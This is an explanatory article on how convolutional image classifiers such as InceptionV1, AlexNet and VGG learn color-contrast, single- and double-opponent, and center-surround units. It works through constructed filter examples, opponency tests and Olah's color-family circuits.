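# Color-contrast and color-opponent units in convolutional image classifiers

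## How a convolutional classifier receives color

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "strawberry" or "school bus". Through most of the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer below. Some of the small pattern detectors in the early layers respond to color. One may respond strongly to orange and not at all to blue, while another responds where a yellow area meets a blue one. These detectors form as the network learns to name objects, without anyone designing them by hand, and they look much like color-sensitive cells in the visual systems of monkeys.

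Researchers made most measurements of such detectors between 2016 and 2021, on networks that are small and old by current standards. Understanding that work requires a little vocabulary from machine learning and the study of color.

### From pixels to units

A digital color image stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), black is (0, 0, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255). The classifier receives the image as a block of numbers with a width, a height and a depth of three, where each of the three slices is a color channel. It gets no separate signal for hue, so it must compute anything about color from these channels.

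A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the block. Each grid, or filter, covers only a few pixels in width and height but always the full depth. In the example that the University of Minnesota's *Lecture 7 Convolutional Neural Networks* uses, a filter five pixels wide and five high passes over a color image of 32 × 32 pixels, so it has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the image value beneath it, adds up the 75 products, and adds one more learned constant, the bias:

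s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₅x₇₅ + b

The filter fits into 28 positions across the image and 28 down, producing a 28 × 28 sheet of numbers. This sheet is one output channel, or unit. Many papers call a unit a neuron or a cell, though some use those words only for the channel's value at one position. Because the same weights apply at every position, a unit responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. With suitable weights on the red, green and blue sheets, it can compute a color difference.

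The sum s can be negative. In the networks discussed here, a rectifier (ReLU, for rectified linear unit) follows each convolution, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. The bias determines how large the weighted sum must be for the unit to produce a nonzero output. With a bias of −2, the weighted sum must exceed 2.

A unit's receptive field at one position is the patch of the image that can affect its response there. In the first layer, this is the area under the filter. A filter in a later layer covers a few neighboring positions in the previous layer's output, with one weight per position for each of that layer's units. Each of those positions already depends on a patch of the image, so receptive fields widen with depth. They widen faster when a filter moves more than one position at a time (the step size is its stride) or when the network applies max pooling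 between some layers. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood, which leaves fewer positions in the grid.

### InceptionV1 and the other networks

The network with the best-mapped early layers is GoogLeNet, which became known as InceptionV1 after Google produced later versions. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which was built for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with learned weights and takes color images of 224 × 224 pixels. Researchers have sorted the 1,056 units of its first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) into families by the patterns they respond to.

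| Layer | Filters | Units | Output grid | Widest receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 × 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 × 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 × 19 |
| mixed3a | 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 in parallel | 256 | 28 × 28 | 59 × 59 |
| mixed3b | 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 in parallel | 480 | 28 × 28 | 91 × 91 |

The filter sizes, unit counts and grids come from Szegedy and colleagues. The receptive fields are calculated from the filter sizes and strides, including the max pooling after conv2d0 and conv2d2. A 1 × 1 filter, as in conv2d1, combines the responses of different conv2d0 units at a single position. It can, for example, add the responses of two units that prefer the same colors in different arrangements. The "mixed" layers are Inception modules, which run filters of several sizes and a pooling branch side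 by side and stack the results. Of the 256 units in mixed3a, 64 come from 1 × 1 filters, 128 from 3 × 3, 32 from 5 × 5 and 32 from the pooling branch.

Only conv2d0 takes the pixels as input. The other four layers get all their color information from the outputs of its 64 units, so the rest of the network cannot detect a color difference that changes none of those outputs.

Szegedy and colleagues subtract a mean from the color channels before the image enters the network. A zero in the first layer's input therefore represents roughly an average pixel, and black becomes a set of negative numbers. In a network without this step, black is zero, so the response to a black image is the same as the response to an all-zero input, whereas the two differ in a network that subtracts the mean.

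Several other networks recur in the literature on color units. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012, made deep convolutional networks the standard approach to image recognition. Its first-layer filters are large, 11 × 11 pixels with a stride of 4. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) found that this layer had little coverage of patterns of medium fineness, and so introduced ZFNet, a revision of AlexNet with 7 × 7 first-layer filters and a stride of 2. VGG-M, from *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), has the same first-layer filter size and stride as ZFNet. Like AlexNet, it has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, but it has more filters. The similarly named VGG-16 is deeper and has 3 × 3 filters throughout. Some of the most careful tests of opponency used much smaller networks trained from scratch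 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes.

The size of the first-layer filters affects which color patterns their units can detect. An 11 × 11 filter can cover a patch of one color and a surround of another. A 3 × 3 filter, as in VGG-16, covers only nine positions, so only units in later layers can detect broader color patterns. First-layer color units in one network may therefore correspond to units in the second or third layer of another.

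### Hue, saturation and lightness

Red, green and blue amounts are convenient for cameras and screens, but people describe colors by hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is the kind of color, such as red, orange or green. Saturation is how far the color is from grey, and lightness is how light or dark it is. Black, white and the greys between them have no hue and are called achromatic.

The most common way to convert RGB values to hue, saturation and lightness is called HSL. With the three channel values on a scale from 0 to 1, lightness L is the average of the largest and the smallest. Saturation is the difference between the largest and the smallest, divided by 1 − |2L − 1|, the largest difference possible at that lightness. Hue is an angle on a circle that depends on which channel is largest and where the middle value falls between the other two. Red is at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°,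 cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°.

Complementary colors sit opposite each other on the circle. On the RGB circle the pairs are red and cyan, green and magenta, and blue and yellow, and the two members of each pair add up to white. (Painters usually pair red with green. The opposite of red in an image file is cyan, because a pixel with no red and full green and blue is cyan.)

RGB values mix color with brightness. For example, an orange with RGB values (200, 100, 50) has a hue of 20°, a saturation of 0.6 and a lightness of 0.49. Dimming it until each value halves gives (100, 50, 25), which has the same hue and saturation but a lightness of about 0.25. No single channel is enough to identify the color as orange. A red value of 100 might belong to a dim orange, a mid-grey or a dark purple, and the network can only tell these apart by comparing the red value with the green and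 blue values. In photographs, the three channels tend to rise and fall together because they all depend on how much light reaches the object.

HSL does not fully separate color from brightness either. Saturated yellow and saturated blue both have a lightness of 0.5, although yellow looks far brighter to a person. A network receives yellow as (1, 1, 0) and blue as (0, 0, 1), so a unit that adds the three channels with equal positive weights, and has no preference for any hue, will give yellow twice the weighted sum that it gives blue. An experimenter who steps through the hue circle at fixed saturation and lightness will see that unit's response rise and fall, and could mistake this for color preference.

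### Opponency

Some colors excite a color-opponent unit, raising its response above a baseline, and others inhibit it, lowering its response below that baseline. The definition comes from physiologists, who recorded from single cells and saw the firing rate rise for some wavelengths of light and drop for others. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) applied it to convolutional networks, using a unit's response to a black image as the baseline. A unit is opponent with respect to a set of stimuli if the set contains one stimulus with f(x) > f(0) and another with f(x) < f(0), where f(x) is the response to stimulus x and f(0) is the response to black. A unit is non-opponent if its response varies but stays on one side of the baseline, and unresponsive if no stimulus in the set changes its response.

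A unit can have a strong color preference without being opponent. Suppose a unit's response is 0.5 to black, 2.0 to red and 0.7 to cyan. It favors red, but it is non-opponent because cyan also raises its response slightly above the level for black. If its response to cyan were 0.1, the unit would be opponent.

Whether a unit counts as color-opponent can also depend on the baseline. Consider a first-layer unit with total weights of 3 on red, 1 on green and 1 on blue, no bias, and an input scale on which black is zero. Red gives 3 and cyan gives 2. Against black, which gives 0, every color excites the unit, so it is non-opponent. Against a mid-grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives 2.5, red excites it and cyan inhibits it, so it is opponent. Harris and colleagues chose black, which is a reasonable convention, but another baseline would classify some units differently.

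A separate difficulty is that the rectifier can hide inhibition. Suppose a unit has a weight of +1 on red and −1 on green, and again no bias. Its weighted sum is 0 for black, 1 for red and −1 for green. The rectifier changes the −1 to 0, so green gives the same output as black. Harris and colleagues therefore use the sum before the rectifier to find the color that inhibits a unit most.

Opponent units differ in how they treat space. A single-opponent unit has no opposing regions within its receptive field, so it responds well to a uniform patch of its preferred color. A clear sky, for example, is an ideal stimulus for a unit that blue excites and yellow inhibits. A double-opponent unit is opponent in both color and space. In the textbook arrangement, red excites the center and green inhibits it, while the signs are reversed in the surround. When red fills the whole receptive field, the responses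 of the center and surround roughly cancel, but when red fills the center and green surrounds it, both regions increase the unit's response. A Hanover College teaching page on such cells gives the example of red berries among green leaves.

Nunez, Shapley and Gordon (2018), in *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception*, showed human observers two kinds of stimuli: a large, uniformly red square for single-opponent cells and a fine checkerboard of red and grey for double-opponent cells. Opposition between center and surround also reduces the effect of lighting. If the light in a scene turns redder, center and surround both receive more red, and much of the change cancels out of the response, as *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* explains. The response to the change in color at the edge of an object remains.

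The working test for networks is looser than this definition. Harris and colleagues count a unit as double-opponent if it responds above baseline to some hues and below baseline to others, and does the same across a set of black-and-white striped patterns. A unit could pass both tests and still respond strongly to a plain red field, whereas a double-opponent cell in the physiologists' sense responds to one only weakly or not at all. A unit whose center and surround cancel perfectly would stay at baseline for every uniform color, so a test that uses only uniform colors would miss it.

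"Color contrast" is a descriptive label that researchers gave to a family of units after seeing that the images that strongly excited them showed one color giving way to a roughly complementary one. Calling a unit opponent is a claim about inhibition, and images that excite a unit are poor evidence for it. If the images that most excite a unit contain both red and cyan, the unit may be measuring the difference between them, or it may respond to both colors alike, with no opposition. Harris and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that inferred opponency from pairs of preferred colors. They also wrote in 2020 that they knew of no prior demonstration that a learned convolutional unit was excited above a baseline by some stimuli and inhibited below it by others. Many color-contrast units may well be opponent, but showing it requires a baseline and a stimulus that drives the response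 below it.

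## How one filter computes a color difference

Writing a first-layer unit's sum with separate labels for the position (p) and the color channel (c) makes its color comparison easier to see:

s = Σₚ Σ꜀ w(p, c) · x(p, c) + b

where w is a weight, x an image value and b the bias. The additions can run in any order, so take one position first. Its three products give a single number that depends only on the color at that point. If the weights there are (1, −1, 0) on red, green and blue, the number is R − G, which is positive for red, negative for green and zero for every grey, because a grey has equal channels. The unit then adds these numbers across all positions. Whether the color comparison stays the same across the filter or reverses partway makes a large difference to what the unit detects.

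### Four small filters

The four filters below are constructed examples, not filters learned by a network. Each covers two positions, left and right, and has no bias. Channel values run from 0 to 1, with black at zero. Grey is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the red–green edge has pure red on the left and pure green on the right, and the white–black edge has white on the left.

| Filter | Left weights (R, G, B) | Right weights (R, G, B) | Uniform grey | Uniform red | Red–green edge | White–black edge |
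|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Filter A computes R − G at both positions and adds the results. Uniform red gives 2 and uniform green gives −2, so A is single-opponent. At the red–green edge, the two results cancel and A gives 0.

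Filter B, which is double-opponent, computes R − G on the left and G − R on the right, then adds the results. Any uniform color gives 0 because the two sides cancel. An edge with red on the left and green on the right gives +2, with +1 from each side, and its mirror image gives −2.

Filter C weights the three channels equally, so it measures the total light on the left minus the total on the right. It is an achromatic edge filter, and it misses the red–green edge because pure red and pure green have the same total. The two sides of most edges in photographs differ in both color and brightness. For example, B and C both give 1 for a red–black edge.

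Filter D subtracts the green value on the right from the red value on the left. It outputs 1 for both uniform red and the white–black edge, so a later layer that received only D's output could not distinguish a red surface from a change in brightness.

Harris and colleagues' working test for double opponency misclassifies both B and D. D passes although it is not double-opponent, because uniform green and a black–white edge each give −1. B is double-opponent but fails, because its response is zero for every uniform hue and every achromatic pattern. Learned filters are seldom as perfectly balanced as B, so the error is smaller in practice.

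### Separating the spatial pattern from the color

Filters A, B and C are all separable, meaning that each equals a spatial pattern multiplied by a color direction. Written as a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel, B has rows (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so the matrix has rank one and equals the spatial pattern (1, −1) times the color direction (1, −1, 0). Likewise, A is (1, 1) times (1, −1, 0), and C is (1, −1) times (1, 1, 1).

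A separable filter can be computed in two steps. Filter B first combines the color channels into a single channel, R − G, then subtracts the right side of that channel from the left. Filter A also computes R − G but adds the two sides. Filter C subtracts the right side from the left, as filter B does, but uses R + G + B instead of R − G.

D has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Neither is a multiple of the other, so D has rank two and no single-channel picture is enough to compute it. It is the sum of two separable filters:

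D = ½ · (1, 1) × (1, −1, 0) + ½ · (1, −1) × (1, 1, 0)

The first term is half of A. The second is half of an edge filter like C, except that it ignores blue. So D is an equal blend of a red-versus-green unit and a brightness-edge unit.

The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, finds a sum like this for any filter. A 7 × 7 filter becomes a matrix W of 49 rows and three columns, and the decomposition writes it as

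W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ

Each u is a spatial pattern of 49 numbers, each v is a color direction of three numbers, and all of them are unit vectors. The singular values σ give the strength of each term, in descending order. There are at most three terms because the matrix has three columns. The first term is the separable filter closest to the original in squared error, and the fraction σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²) measures how close it is. The fraction is 1 for A, B and C, and ½ for D.

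The fraction is more useful than the rank for trained filters, which always have small irregularities. If B had a stray weight of 0.2 on blue at its right position, its rank would be two, but the fraction would still be 0.995.

Reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves their product unchanged, so v₁ alone does not determine which of two opposite colors excites the unit at a given position. The decomposition also forces the three color directions to be at right angles, so the second and third may reflect that constraint more than anything the network learned.

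Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, used the decomposition to speed up an ImageNet-trained network with 96 first-layer filters of 7 × 7 pixels. They kept only the first term of each filter, then sorted the 96 color directions into groups and gave every filter in a group the same direction. Test error rose by 1.43% with 24 shared directions, 3.5% with 12 and 24.1% with four. Fitting the approximation to the statistics of the input images instead of the raw weights reduced these increases to 0.4%, 0.7% and 5.9%. With 12 directions, brief retraining removed the increase.

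That network could therefore classify about as well with a fully separable first layer. Denton and colleagues also remarked that the simplified filters looked like cleaned-up versions of the originals. But accuracy is an indirect test, because a filter could have a second color direction that classification hardly needs.

### What the rectifier discards

After the rectifier, B still gives 2 for an edge with red on the left, but its −2 for an edge with green on the left becomes 0, the same as for uniform grey or black. If B were the only unit in its layer, the next layer could not distinguish that edge from a uniform grey or black patch.

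A second unit, −B, has the sign of every weight reversed and responds to the edge that B misses. It gives 2 for the green–red edge and 0 for the red–green one. Subtracting its output from B's recovers the original signed sum. Adding the two outputs gives the sum's absolute value, which responds to a red–green boundary whichever side is red. A 1 × 1 layer such as InceptionV1's conv2d1 can do either. A also needs a second unit, so that one signals red and the other green.

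Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, found such pairs in AlexNet. For each first-layer filter, they found the most nearly opposite filter by cosine similarity, which is 1 for filters with the same pattern of weights and −1 for exact opposites. (B and −B score −1, while A and B score 0.) The scores of these pairs centered well below zero, while those of random filters were only slightly below it. In deeper layers, the scores were closer to zero. The scores include both color and achromatic filters.

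They suspected that the rectifier caused the pairing, and tested this by replacing it in the lower layers with a function called CReLU, which outputs both max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0) for a filter response s. This lets one filter signal both a pattern and its opposite. The opposite pairs disappeared from the networks that used CReLU, which is good evidence for their explanation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a CReLU network with half as many filters had an average error of 36.20%, against 38.52% for the original, and used 0.7 million weights instead of 1.4 million.

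They also tried taking the absolute value of each sum, which would make red and green indistinguishable in a unit like A. On CIFAR-100 this network's average error was 37.24%, better than with the ordinary rectifier but worse than with CReLU, even though it had twice as many weights as the smaller CReLU network.

### The bias and the resting response

The bias is a unit's sum for an all-zero input, so it sets the level from which the response rises or falls. If A has a bias of 0.5, black and grey give 0.5. A dull green of (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) lowers the sum to 0.1, and this drop is still visible after the rectifier. Pure green lowers the sum to −1.5, which becomes 0. With a bias of −0.5, black and every green give 0 after the rectifier. A pale pink of (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) also gives 0, because R must exceed G by more than 0.25 before the unit produces any output. Both versions of A make the same color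 comparison, but only the one with positive bias can show inhibition in its output.

Subtracting a mean from the input acts like a second bias. If μ(c) is the mean of channel c, the sum becomes

s = Σₚ Σ꜀ w(p, c) · x(p, c) + b − Σ꜀ μ(c) · W(c)

where W(c) is the total of the filter's weights on channel c. The shift depends only on those totals. They are zero for B and C, so subtracting the mean does not affect either filter. A has totals of (2, −2, 0). With means of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 for red, green and blue, the shift is −0.1, so black gives −0.1 and an average pixel gives 0. A unit with a weight of 1 on every channel at both positions shifts by −2.7.

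Many training recipes, including the one Shang and colleagues used, also divide each channel by its standard deviation. This is equivalent to dividing the filter's weights on that channel by the same number, so the weights need that correction before they can describe a color direction in the original image.

### Why color filters look blurred

Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern alternates within a given distance. Achromatic first-layer filters often have several thin parallel stripes, whereas color filters have broad, soft patches and therefore a lower spatial frequency. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes this division in ResNet-34, a 34-layer classifier. Some of its 64 first-layer filters are smooth and divide between two nearly complementary colors. Others resemble Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade toward the edges.

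*On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) found that the width of the filter also matters. Double-opponent units were common where filters were around 10 pixels wide, in the first layer of AlexNet and the fourth layer of two VGG networks. Narrower filters, such as those in the first layer of the VGG networks, mostly responded to a single hue across their whole width. B needs only two positions, so a 3 × 3 filter has room for a color reversal. Such filters mostly resemble A, however, which suggests that reversals over one or two pixels are of little use to these networks.

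Human vision is less sensitive to fine detail in color than in brightness. *Color and luminance information in natural scenes* (Párraga, Brelstaff and colleagues, 1998) examined whether this is because natural scenes contain little fine color detail, using 29 images that recorded many wavelengths at each pixel. According to Párraga (2002), earlier work showed that general natural scenes have no difference between color and brightness that would account for the human bias. The 1998 paper suggests three other reasons: fine color detail matters little for what primates do, the eye filters it out to compensate for flaws in its optics, or a biological bottleneck blocks it. Only the first could apply directly to a network that receives all three color channels at every pixel.

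Photographs lose some color detail when saved as JPEG files. The format splits an image into luma, which is roughly brightness, and two chroma channels that carry color. Files often store chroma at half the width and height, a scheme known as 4:2:0. *CNNs for JPEGs* (2023) reports that its subset of ImageNet used this scheme. However, *Learning in the Frequency Domain* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the average ImageNet photograph as 482 × 415 pixels, and a classifier with a 224 × 224 input shrinks it to roughly half that size. This discards the finest brightness detail as well, leaving color and brightness at nearly the same resolution. The file format therefore probably explains little of the blur in classifiers with small inputs.

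Even where scenes and files contain fine color detail, images may contain less of it than fine luma detail. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), reducing the chroma resolution of an example image eightfold produced an average error of 6.44 grey levels, compared with 10.15 for the same reduction in luma. The smaller error could mean that chroma has less fine detail, or only that it varies less than luma at every scale.

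Xu and colleagues measured which detail a classifier uses. They divided each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and expressed each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from uniform to finely checkered. Doing this for luma and two chroma channels gave 192 inputs. The network learned a switch for each input, and training penalized every switch left on. For both classifying images and outlining objects, the network kept coarse patterns much more often than fine ones, and luma more often than chroma. ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, lost little or no accuracy with as many as 87.5% of the inputs removed.

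The result suggests that fine color is of little use for classification, but ResNet-50 received these images at 448 × 448 pixels, close to their original size. At that size, 4:2:0 storage may already have removed the information from most of the fine chroma inputs, so the switches would have had no reason to keep them.

A similar problem affects the comparison of storage schemes in *CNNs for JPEGs*. Full-resolution chroma improved accuracy by at most 0.8% over 4:2:0, but the original files were already 4:2:0, and saving them again at full resolution cannot restore lost detail. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) tested sets of closely related categories and found that schemes with more chroma generally gave better accuracy than 4:2:0, though none was a clear winner, so fine color seems to have some use for such categories. A more direct test would be to train the same classifier on sharp-color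 and blurred-color versions of uncompressed images and compare the first-layer filters.

Noise may be another reason color filters tend to be broader than brightness filters. The three channels of a photograph rise and fall together, so differences between them tend to be small. If red exceeds green by 0.02 across a patch, and each channel has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise in R − G at one pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.028, which is larger than the difference itself. Averaging over 16 pixels reduces it to 0.007. A broad color filter can therefore measure a difference that a narrow one would miss, while brightness differences are often large enough for narrow filters to work.

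*Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) gives indirect support to explanations that do not depend on classification. The autoencoders in that study learned to reconstruct images without object labels. They became most sensitive to coarse patterns in color and to patterns of medium fineness in brightness, and they were always sensitive to a narrower range of patterns in color than in brightness. Autoencoders with more layers matched human vision less well and suppressed red–green detail too strongly.

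Whole networks retain more fine color than their first-layer filters might suggest. *JLD* (2026) uses a trained network to measure how different two images look. At the finest pattern that pixels can represent, the network's red–green response was 0.208 of its peak and its blue–yellow response 0.274, while human sensitivity is close to zero. The method blurs the chroma channels before the network receives the image, to match human judgments better. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human* (2025) tested large general-purpose vision models with faint striped patterns in brightness and in color. Some, such as DINOv2, were most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness, mainly in the achromatic tests, but they did not follow the human sensitivity curves.

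## The color families in InceptionV1's first five layers

In 2020 Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. The members of a family respond to similar patterns, often the same pattern at different angles or in different colors. Color-contrast units appear in all five layers. Color center-surround units, which respond most strongly to one color in the middle of their receptive field and another around it, first appear in conv2d2. Units that separate color from black and white first appear in mixed3a.

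Olah's team examined units using feature visualization, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until a unit responds strongly to it. They also looked at photographs that excite each unit and at the weights connecting it to the layers below and above. They studied some units in enough depth to fill whole articles, and spent a few minutes on many others. They called the families ad hoc and human-defined, and suspected that some were real while others were categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in.

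A color label based on a unit's weights is a claim about what the unit computes, which anyone can check by arithmetic, while a label based on visualizations covers only what excites the unit. The team used each unit's visualization to represent it, much as a programmer gives a variable a readable name, and warned that the picture does not capture everything the unit does.

Automated labels also have problems. Network Dissection, which matches each unit to the human-annotated concept it correlates with best, linked unit 372 of mixed3b to cats, but Olah's team thought the unit detected left-pointing whiskers.

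### The untidy first layer

Olah's team found color-contrast units and Gabor filters in the first layer of every vision model they had looked at. In InceptionV1, these two families make up 85% of conv2d0's filters, or about 54 of the 64, according to *Distill*, a post about the taxonomy in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. These labels are the easiest to check because conv2d0's weights apply directly to pixels, so anyone can draw a filter as a small color picture and see which colors it favors on each side.

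In InceptionV1 those pictures are messy. The team said they had no way of knowing why, but guessed that the training signal reached the first layer poorly. A network learns by measuring its error at the output and passing corrections backward layer by layer, and over 22 layers the corrections can become very small. InceptionV1 predates the common use of two techniques that make deep networks easier to train: batch normalization, which rescales each layer's responses during training, and Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's updates. Szegedy and colleagues had also worried about weak corrections and attached two extra classifiers to middle layers to strengthen them.

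TF-Slim, a code library from Google, includes a later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed this version's first-layer filters instead of the original's because they are cleaner, which they thought was probably due to batch normalization. But two versions of a network usually differ in other aspects of training too, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

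### From contrast units to center-surround units

In conv2d1, the 1 × 1 layer, Olah's team found color-contrast units that tolerate more variation in the pattern than those in conv2d0.

Part of the tolerance comes from the max pooling between the two layers, which takes the maximum over 3 × 3 groups of positions. Positions in conv2d0 are two pixels apart, so a group spans four pixels from its first position to its last, and a boundary can shift by a few pixels and still produce the same maximum. The 1 × 1 filter adds to the tolerance when it sums opposite units, such as filter B and its negative. The sum doesn't preserve the order of the colors, so a later unit that depends on the order must get that information from another conv2d1 unit.

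The next layer, conv2d2, has 3 × 3 filters, so its units can give the same input different weights in different places. About a quarter of its units are line detectors. Texture and color detectors, including the first color center-surround units, also become a major part of the layer.

Olah and colleagues traced how such units form. In their example, several green–purple contrast units at different angles feed two center-surround units, one with a green center and a purple surround and the other with the colors reversed. In a simplified version, the unit with the green center has a bias of −2 and receives input from two contrast units at each of four places (left, right, top and bottom). One contrast unit has a weight of +1 and outputs 1 if a green–purple boundary runs through that place with the green side facing the center. The other has a weight of −1 and outputs 1 if the green side faces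 away.

| Image | Weighted sum | Output after bias and rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| Green disk on purple | 4 | 2 |
| Purple disk on green | −4 | 0 |
| Vertical green stripe on purple | 2 | 0 |
| One boundary, at the left, green toward the center | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform green or purple | 0 | 0 |

The green disk is the only image with the right boundary on all four sides, so it alone exceeds the bias. Each contrast unit in this arrangement has a positive weight on one side of the center and a negative weight on the opposite side. As the unit's angle changes, the positive weight moves around the center by the same angle. The color circuit combines these rotated inputs into an output with no preferred direction. Olah and colleagues found the same rotating pattern, with inputs and outputs swapped, in high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets a smooth area.

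A center-surround unit could also get its input from units that respond to plain patches of color, with positive weights on green in the middle and negative weights on green around it. If the middle outweighed the surround, uniform green would excite the unit. So a unit labeled "center-surround" may or may not be double-opponent in the physiologists' sense, and a visualization with a green middle and a purple rim would look much the same either way.

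### Comparing a color with its absence

Up to conv2d2, color-contrast units respond where a color meets a near-complement, such as blue and yellow. From mixed3a on, color units often compare a color with no color at all. Some units respond to black-and-white areas, and Olah's team traced one of these back to its inputs. Almost all of its large weights are negative, and they fall on units that detect color. The team described its computation roughly as

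NOT (color₁ OR color₂ OR color₃ OR …)

A small constructed version has four color inputs, each with a weight of −0.8, and a bias of 0.5:

s = 0.5 − 0.8 × (red + yellow + green + blue)

The inputs have already passed through a rectifier, so they are never negative and each can only lower the sum. A grey patch leaves all four inputs at zero, and the unit outputs 0.5. A strong red input of 1 lowers the sum to −0.3, which the rectifier turns into 0, and a strong yellow, green or blue input does the same. Any one color is enough to switch the unit off, so the negative weights make the unit compute the NOT of an OR over the four colors.

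The logical formula is only approximate, because the real inputs vary in strength. If a pale red patch gives the red input a value of 0.25, the output is 0.3. If the patch also gives the yellow input 0.25, the output falls to 0.1. The unit therefore measures roughly how grey an area is. A real unit of this kind needs a positive bias or some positive weights, because with negative weights alone the sum would never rise above zero.

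Under Harris and colleagues' definition, the constructed unit is non-opponent for uniform hues because every saturated hue lowers its output from the 0.5 it gives for black. The unit still depends strongly on color.

Color units don't respond to a grey patch, so they pass no signal for it to the next layer. Black-and-white units respond to grey with a positive signal, which the next layer can weight differently at each position. To show how later units use this signal, Olah and colleagues grouped units of the previous layer into two weighted combinations, one for color of any hue and one for black and white. Some later units have opposite preferences for the two combinations on the two sides of the receptive field. One such unit responds where a colored area on the left meets a grey area on the right, and others respond to the same pattern at other angles. Later in the network, units of this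 type combine into units with a grey center and a colored surround, or the reverse. This circuit has the same structure as the green–purple circuit, with grey in place of one of the colors.

Olah's team pointed out that black-and-white units also allow the network to detect greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. A later unit responds to black-and-white portraits.

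Reading weights in mixed3a and mixed3b is less direct than in conv2d0. Some units in these layers belong to a branch where a 1 × 1 layer reduces the number of channels before a 5 × 5 layer. The team multiplied the two layers' weights together and treated the product as a single filter, although a rectifier sits between them. On a given image, the rectifier may set some of the intermediate channels to zero, so the product describes the connection's average tendency better than its effect on any one image. The circuit diagrams also show only the inputs with the strongest weights.

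### Families that repeat around the hue circle

Many color units are variants of one another. One center-surround unit prefers red in the middle and cyan around it, another prefers yellow surrounded by blue, and so on around the color wheel. Olah and colleagues call this hue equivariance. A set of units is equivariant to a change in the image if the change only swaps responses among the units. Their main example is a family of ten curve detectors at different angles. When the image rotates around a point, the strongest response passes from one detector to the next. In a complete hue family, shifting the hue of every pixel by 60° would move the response from the red-center unit to the yellow-center unit.

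Color-contrast units vary by hue and by angle. If a unit prefers yellow on the left and blue on the right, rotating its hues by 180° has the same effect as rotating the whole pattern by 180°, since both put blue on the left and yellow on the right. Six hues and eight angles therefore give 48 combinations but only 24 different units. Center-surround units have no angle, so six hues give six different units, and a green center with a purple surround is a different pattern from a purple center with a green surround.

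The weights between layers also follow the families. In one example from Olah and colleagues, with center-surround units in two successive layers, each upper unit has a positive weight from the lower unit with the same hue, negative weights from units with slightly different hues, and weights near zero from units with very different hues. The negative weights narrow the upper units' hue preferences. The table shows the result for an object with a red center if each upper unit has a weight of 1 on its own hue and −0.5 on the two neighboring hues.

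| Preferred center hue | Response in the lower layer | Weighted sum in the upper layer | Output of the upper layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Magenta | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the lower layer, red also partly excites the yellow and magenta units, but in the upper layer only the red unit responds. Olah and colleagues observed that in earlier layers the inhibition comes from very different hues rather than similar ones. They attribute this to the network having already separated the very different hues by the later layers, leaving similar ones to tell apart.

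These units were chosen because their weights were clean. Others respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. Families also have missing members, and one member may have slightly different connections from the rest. Finding the families took a lot of searching through units by hand.

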